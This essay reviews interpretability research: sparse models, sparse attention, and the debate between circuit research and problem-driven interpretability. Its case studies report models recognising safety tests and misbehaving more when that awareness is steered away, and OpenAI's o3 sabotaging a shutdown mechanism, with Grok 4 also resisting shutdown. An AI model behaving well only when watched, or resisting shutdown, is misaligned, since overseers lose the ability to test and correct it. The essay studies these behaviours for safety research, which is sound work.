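Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making the weights sparser produces smaller circuits but a less capable model. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but the researchers could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still lists this as an open problem. The models in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a testbed for interpretability methods, have five layers and were trained on simple children's stories.

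The OpenAI researchers don't expect sparse models to match the most capable systems, so the value of sparse circuits depends largely on whether they can explain dense models. The researchers trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models share some signals, but they don't show that the dense model processes them with the same circuit.

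### Sparse attention in existing models

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started from trained models and made only their attention sparse. They added a gate gᵢⱼ to each head, which is either 0 or 1 for every pair of token positions:

output at i = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

In an ordinary head, the softmax gives every earlier token some weight, but a gate of 0 cuts the link. Further training sets as many gates to 0 as possible while keeping the model's loss near its original value.

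| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss after | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links left open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Draye and colleagues then ranked the heads by activation patching and counted how many it took to recover 90 per cent of the logit difference. To copy a letter from a repeated sequence, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version 9, most of which looked like clear induction heads. Across all the tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. The size of the gap depends partly on the procedure, because the main results rank heads on one prompt at a time and the researchers reported, for each model, whichever of zero and mean ablation gave the smaller circuit.

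Sparse attention also helps with the main gap in attribution graphs. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80 per cent of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2. With so few heads, the researchers could trace which features made each head attend to "large".

This approach works on far larger models than weight-sparse training does, and OLMo-7B kept most of its performance on standard tests. But the circuits are those of the retrained model, which may use a different mechanism from the original even with a similar loss. The 9 heads may do work that the original model divided among 61. The method also leaves the MLPs dense, so it helps little with arithmetic or factual recall, where most of the unexplained computation happens in the MLPs.

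## Starting from a problem or from a circuit

Wang and colleagues studied the name task because it has short prompts and a clear right answer, though nobody needed GPT-2 small to get names right. In a circuit survey, researchers choose tasks because they are easy to study, find the circuits behind them, and add these to the known circuits. In problem-driven interpretability, researchers start from a problem with a model and use whatever method solves it, even if that method doesn't involve studying the model's internals.

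| | Circuit survey | Problem-driven interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | A task with short prompts and a clear right answer | Something harmful or unexplained that a model does |
| Model | Often a small open model, such as GPT-2 small | A model that shows the problem, often one of the most capable |
| Methods | Patching, ablation and automatic search | Any, starting with the simplest |
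| Success | A faithful circuit whose components have clear roles | A measurable gain on the problem |
| When to stop | When the circuit passes its tests | When the problem is solved, or a time limit passes without progress |

Many projects combine the two approaches. Merullo and colleagues compared circuits for two tasks, then used the comparison to correct GPT-2 medium's errors about colours. More ambitious circuit research aims to understand whole networks and treats small circuits as steps towards that. OpenAI's project on weight-sparse models is an example.

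### From a distant goal to a measurable task

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team published Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why the team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main aim. Progress had disappointed them. Self-repair made ablations hard to interpret, sparse autoencoders kept leaving large errors, and most techniques struggled with models that reason at length and act over many steps. The team wants its work to help make artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) safe, and it recommends this procedure:

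1. Choose a "North Star", a stepping stone towards the final goal. To check whether future models behave as intended, for example, researchers need to stop models from acting differently when they recognise a test.
2. Choose a proxy task, which measures progress towards the North Star on a current model. Here, it could be to find a model that behaves better under test and suppress that effect.
3. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. Use or invent complicated methods only if these fail.
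4. Keep checking that the proxy task still tracks the North Star, and replace it if it doesn't.

Exploratory projects can start from curiosity, without a proxy task, but they need a time limit, and the team aims for two weeks. After that, researchers should look for a concrete prediction that tests what they have found. If they can't find one, they should extend the project at most once.

In one such project, researchers compared a model trained to reason step by step with the base model it came from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and reconsidered. The researchers guessed that the base model could already reconsider but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to reconsider. The combination recovered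 a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

Google DeepMind advises against exploring very small models such as GPT-2 small, because their quirks may not carry over to advanced ones. Projects on such models need an especially convincing goal and proxy task. This advice would rule out many circuit surveys, but not all research on circuits. A proxy task can test understanding by requiring a prediction, as long as the prediction is about the model's behaviour and not just about interpretability concepts. The bracket-counting circuit in the weight-sparse model meets this condition, because researchers used it to predict which lists the model would close wrongly.

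Three cases show the approach in practice. None of them needed a circuit.

| Problem | What worked | Needed model internals? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises safety tests | Steering vectors | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to resist shutdown | Reading its reasoning and changing the prompt | No |
| Detecting harmful requests | Linear probes | Yes |

Advocates of the approach chose these examples, so the table doesn't show how often a circuit would help.

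### Steering a model that recognises tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it in 100 invented scenarios in which it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, it never misbehaved. But more than 80 per cent of the time, it said that the scenario looked like a test, so it might have behaved well only for that reason.

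The researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent this awareness. They took four from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The difference between the activations at the last token of each prompt gives a vector:

v = x_fictional − x_real

They then ran the scenarios again and subtracted a multiple of this vector at every token position i:

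x′ᵢ = xᵢ − αv

where α sets the strength. Suppose an activation has a value of 5 along this direction and steering subtracts 3. Later layers then receive 2. But at a position where the value was 0, they receive −3, which may never occur naturally. Strong steering can therefore damage the model, and the researchers adjusted the strength by trial and error.

They also tried ten features from sparse autoencoders. Steering against any of the fourteen directions made the model mention tests less often. Misbehaviour rose to 8 or 9 per cent with the most effective directions and stayed between 0 and 5 per cent with most others. Ten random features applied at the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so the effect was not just general damage to the model.

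Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few per cent on 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero on scenarios about financial crime. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the original scenarios without steering, so the new model still did slightly better with its awareness of testing suppressed. Google DeepMind goes too far in concluding that the original tests had measured this awareness, not good behaviour. Anthropic's conclusion that the awareness explains part of the improvement fits the results better.

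This experiment required access to the model's internals, but nobody traced a circuit, so the cause remains uncertain. The vectors might also encode something about ethical behaviour, or steering might have impaired the model's reasoning. Recognising a test might remind the model of its principles, without any intention to deceive. Anthropic suggests that circuit-finding methods could help explain the effect.

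### Apparent resistance to shutdown

The second case began with an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*. A model had to solve a series of maths problems, but partway through, it learned that requesting the next one would shut it down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. One possible explanation was a drive for self-preservation.

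Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers read what the model wrote just after the shutdown notice. Whenever it had been told in advance to allow the shutdown but did something else first, it wrote that it had to finish the maths task or save its progress. They suspected it was unclear to the model which instruction took priority, so they changed the instructions. The table shows how often Gemini requested the next problem immediately, over 1,000 runs per version. Looking at a file first counted as non-compliance.

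| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| Same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

The last three versions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. The researchers did not use the internals of either company's models. Written reasoning can be an unreliable guide to what a model computes, but here the researchers tested the explanation suggested by the reasoning by changing the prompt.

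However, the result is specific to this setting. Palisade's *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials and also found that the wording mattered. But clearer instructions did not always work. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under a stricter instruction. In Google DeepMind's version of the experiment, Palisade's clearer prompts worked less well than DeepMind's own.

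Critics also object that the explanation misses the main worry. A model that resists shutdown in order to finish a task is already treating its own survival as a means to an end, even if an explicit instruction can override this. Developers can't write an instruction for every harmful means a model might find. Google DeepMind makes the narrower, well-supported claim that this experiment provides little evidence for self-preservation, and doesn't claim to rule it out.

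### The retreat from sparse autoencoders

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress mainly by how accurately a few active features could reconstruct the original activations. It found better designs, but couldn't say what a smaller reconstruction error would let anyone do.

Practical tests were more informative. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that the detector hadn't seen in training. Their baseline was a linear probe, which computes

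score = w · x + b

from an activation vector x, with weights w and a constant b learned from labelled examples. A probe built on an autoencoder uses a few feature activations instead of x. The team had expected it to generalise better, because each feature should have a clear meaning. It did worse than the ordinary probe, and the team reduced its research on autoencoders.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, examined further uses, such as finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data. Autoencoders looked promising at first, but simple baselines achieved similar results. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects, so the two are not fully independent.

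The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things researchers did not know to look for. Researchers have used them to find, for example, that models have features for whether they can recall facts about a person or place. Steering with these features could make a model invent an answer instead of saying it did not know. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, researchers used autoencoders to find features that had become more active on the test scenarios during training. The evidence against autoencoders mainly concerns problems where researchers already know what they want to detect and can collect labelled examples.

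### Whether a finding leads to a decision

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a test that applies to both approaches. A finding is actionable if it leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. They rate research on concreteness (how precisely researchers specify an action) and validation (how well they have shown that it works). A claim such as "This could inform safety research" rates low on both.

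They place Wang and colleagues' research on names and Conmy and colleagues' research on automatic search at the low end of both scales. They value this research as groundwork for others, but it recommended no particular action. They place Meng and colleagues' editing of facts and Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 near the top.

A high rating requires a comparison with ordinary methods such as prompting and further training, because beating other interpretability methods may mean little. An intervention should also work in other settings and leave unrelated abilities intact. Component circuits have trouble with the latter, because removing one often harms performance on other tasks as much as on its own.

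An action based on a finding can succeed even if the finding contributed little, as Hase and colleagues showed for causal tracing and the editing of facts. To show that a finding was useful, researchers have to compare the action with the same kind of action chosen without the finding. Zhang and colleagues did not make this comparison for their arithmetic heads.

Orgad and colleagues do not ask every project to pass this test immediately. They want the field to reward practical results, which reviewers may dismiss as mere engineering, and to record which findings eventually prove useful. They also count better model performance as a useful outcome, though some safety researchers worry about making models more capable.

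### The case for circuit research

One of the OpenAI researchers behind the weight-sparse models has defended the aim of fully understanding networks, arguing first that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A model may behave well because of its values or because it expects to be caught, and outside tests may not distinguish the two. The researcher compares full understanding to using a software debugger. A programmer can piece together what went wrong from print statements, but a debugger shows each step and often reveals several false assumptions at once. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 case, for example, steering showed that awareness of testing affects behaviour, but left open several explanations with different implications for safety.

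The second argument is that understanding may outlast today's models. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't predict when it will stop working. Similarly, a programmer who changes settings until a bug disappears can't tell whether the next update will bring it back. Developers who can explain why a method works can check whether the conditions it depends on still hold in a new model, or predict failures, as researchers did with the bracket counter.

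Circuit researchers can also measure progress without an exact definition of full understanding. They can replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its written description and check how much worse the model becomes, or test a circuit with causal scrubbing. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones and can make them stricter as methods improve. But they may have less incentive to use stricter tests, because a result that passes one may look no more impressive than an older result. The proposed remedy is for the field to give more credit for rigour.

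There has been progress by these measures. The heads in the 2022 name circuit have a total of 1,664 channels. In the weight-sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons account for behaviours of roughly similar complexity, under a somewhat stricter ablation. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI trained new models to be interpretable, while Wang and colleagues explained an existing one. Researchers hope to make a model like GPT-1 fully interpretable, learn which structures recur, and use them to understand larger models.

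Induction heads are the best evidence that this can happen. Researchers first identified them in two-layer models, the kind of artificial setting that Nanda's team now advises against, and later found them in much larger ones. Induction heads also influenced the design of state-space models, which read text into a running summary of fixed size, without attending back to individual tokens. According to Orgad and colleagues, traditional state-space models lacked a mechanism like induction heads, and this directly influenced the design of Mamba, a newer one that updates its summary selectively. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with improvements in two others, H3 and BASED.

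This practical result came from research that was not aimed at such an application. However, it improved models' capabilities, not their safety. It also came from one unusually general circuit, so it is little evidence of how useful a circuit for comparing years would be.

### Research without a known use

Some critics of the pragmatic approach argue that nobody can plan the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. If they had considered only projects likely to produce useful results within ten years, they might have chosen different ones.

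Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, makes a similar argument with the history of glassmaking. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, made a very useful product, lenses for spectacles. In 1609, Galileo ground his own lenses from Murano glass and built a telescope. Venice's senators valued it for spotting distant ships and doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, without any practical reason, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI gives researchers a similar chance to study what thinking is, because they can inspect every step of a second kind of intelligence.

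After a reader objected that Galileo's curiosity was not idle, Bau added that Galileo was already interested in whether the Earth orbits the Sun. This makes the example a better argument for basic research on important questions than for circuit surveys. Galileo looked at the sky because he had a question about it, whereas researchers doing a survey often choose a task because they expect its circuit to be easy to find. Historical examples are also biased towards success, since few people remember the curiosity-driven projects that led nowhere.

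Nanda's team agrees that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and that some researchers should do it. But it thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it. It also thinks most long-term progress consists of shorter steps that researchers can test along the way. The two-week limit is meant to make researchers decide whether to continue. A team can try several approaches to the same hard problem, one after another.

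Others doubt that full understanding is possible. A model contains far more detail than a person can remember. To answer even one question with certainty, a researcher would have to show that no other part of the model changes the answer, and self-repair and negative heads make this hard. In the discussion of *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), Rohin Shah observed that circuits could not recover 99 per cent of a model's performance, even on one piece of behaviour, while remaining small. Weight-sparse circuits are much smaller, but they only had to reach a fixed loss on each task.

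### The risk of overfitting to a proxy

The main danger of the problem-driven approach is that researchers may get better at the proxy task without getting closer to the real goal. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only recognises explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie. To use invented numbers, if 90 of 100 lies in a test set contain an admission but only 10 of 100 do in real use, the detector would catch at most 90% of the lies in the test and 10% in real use.

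| | Lies caught in the test set | Lies caught in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Detector that recognises only admissions | 90 | 10 |
| Detector that recognises 70% of all lies | 70 | 70 |

A researcher who relied on the test set would choose the wrong detector. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the pragmatic approach but warns of this risk throughout. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers can't pursue understanding and successful interventions side by side, because the measure of successful interventions tends to replace understanding as the goal. The recommended safeguards are to test on different data and to keep asking how a method could do well on the proxy but fail at the goal. These help only with failures that researchers can anticipate or already have data for.

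Circuit research has the same problem, since faithfulness is also a proxy. A learned mask can reproduce a model's outputs with the wrong edges, as in the six-piece explanation of the word "her". Reconstruction error in autoencoders, another proxy, improved without a matching gain in usefulness. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about how to measure progress. Nanda's team wants to judge reverse engineering by its results on practical tasks. Defenders of reverse engineering want stricter tests of the explanations themselves, partly because the most important use, checking a model that might hide its intentions, has no fully realistic test yet.

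Some researchers follow looser rules than Nanda's team recommends. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic ran the steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the leading example of problem-driven research, after wondering what would happen if it steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for checking a result at the end, but not for guiding the research. Searching for the vector that caused the most misbehaviour would also have been a mistake, because the aim was to find out how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Google DeepMind thinks this looser approach suits a team with unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where much is left to discover.

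### When to search for components

Searching for components makes most sense when simpler methods have shown an effect but can't explain it. If a new prompt solves the problem, as it did for Gemini, a circuit may add little. If the aim is detection and labelled examples are available, a probe is the obvious first choice. A circuit becomes useful when the right decision depends on the mechanism, as when developers may want to know whether a model will fail on longer inputs or whether two errors have the same cause.

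The behaviour must also suit the method. Patching requires prompts that differ in one relevant respect and a way to score the result, ideally at a single token. These are not directly available when a model reasons for thousands of words before acting, and each run may take a different course. Researchers may first have to find a short step where the outcome is decided, as they did with "Wait".

The open question about Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how such a search could work, though the experiment is hypothetical:

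1. Write pairs of scenarios that are identical except for a detail that reveals the test, and keep those where the model chooses differently.
2. Find the first token where the choices diverge, and use the logit difference between them as the score.
3. Patch the steering direction alone, to confirm that it carries the relevant signal.
4. Use path patching to find which heads and MLPs read the signal and pass it on.
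5. Test whether the same components also respond to reminders about ethics in scenarios that do not look like tests.

If they do, that would support the explanation that a test reminds the model of its principles. If they respond only to signs of a test, that explanation becomes less likely. Either result would be more useful than a list of components, because it would help developers decide whether to train the model differently or make their tests more realistic. The researchers would still need to check for backup components and show that changing the components they found does not harm unrelated abilities.

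A repair also requires components that are specific to the problem. Even then, a correct diagnosis may not lead to a usable fix, as with the colour task in GPT-2 medium. When whole components serve many tasks, it is probably safer to edit a direction or a set of neurons.

### Internals in safety audits

Anthropic recommended in 2025 that examining a model's internals become a standard part of safety testing before release. Lindsey's team also took part in the audit of Claude Opus 4.5. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, again lists analyses of the model's internals alongside behavioural tests. So at least one major developer has continued the practice, but the term "internals" covers probes, steering and features as well as circuits.

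For the safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind instead read transcripts from the model's training, looking for strange behaviour and signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. The team found some of both, including expressions of frustration. It had made less progress with the transcripts before it decided what to look for.

Nanda's team, which used to pursue complete reverse engineering, has changed its position most clearly. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. Researchers who work on weight-sparse models still pursue a version of that vision. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability, and Wiblin puts the whole field at hundreds of people. Both camps want some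 research of each kind to continue, so they disagree mainly about which kind needs more people.
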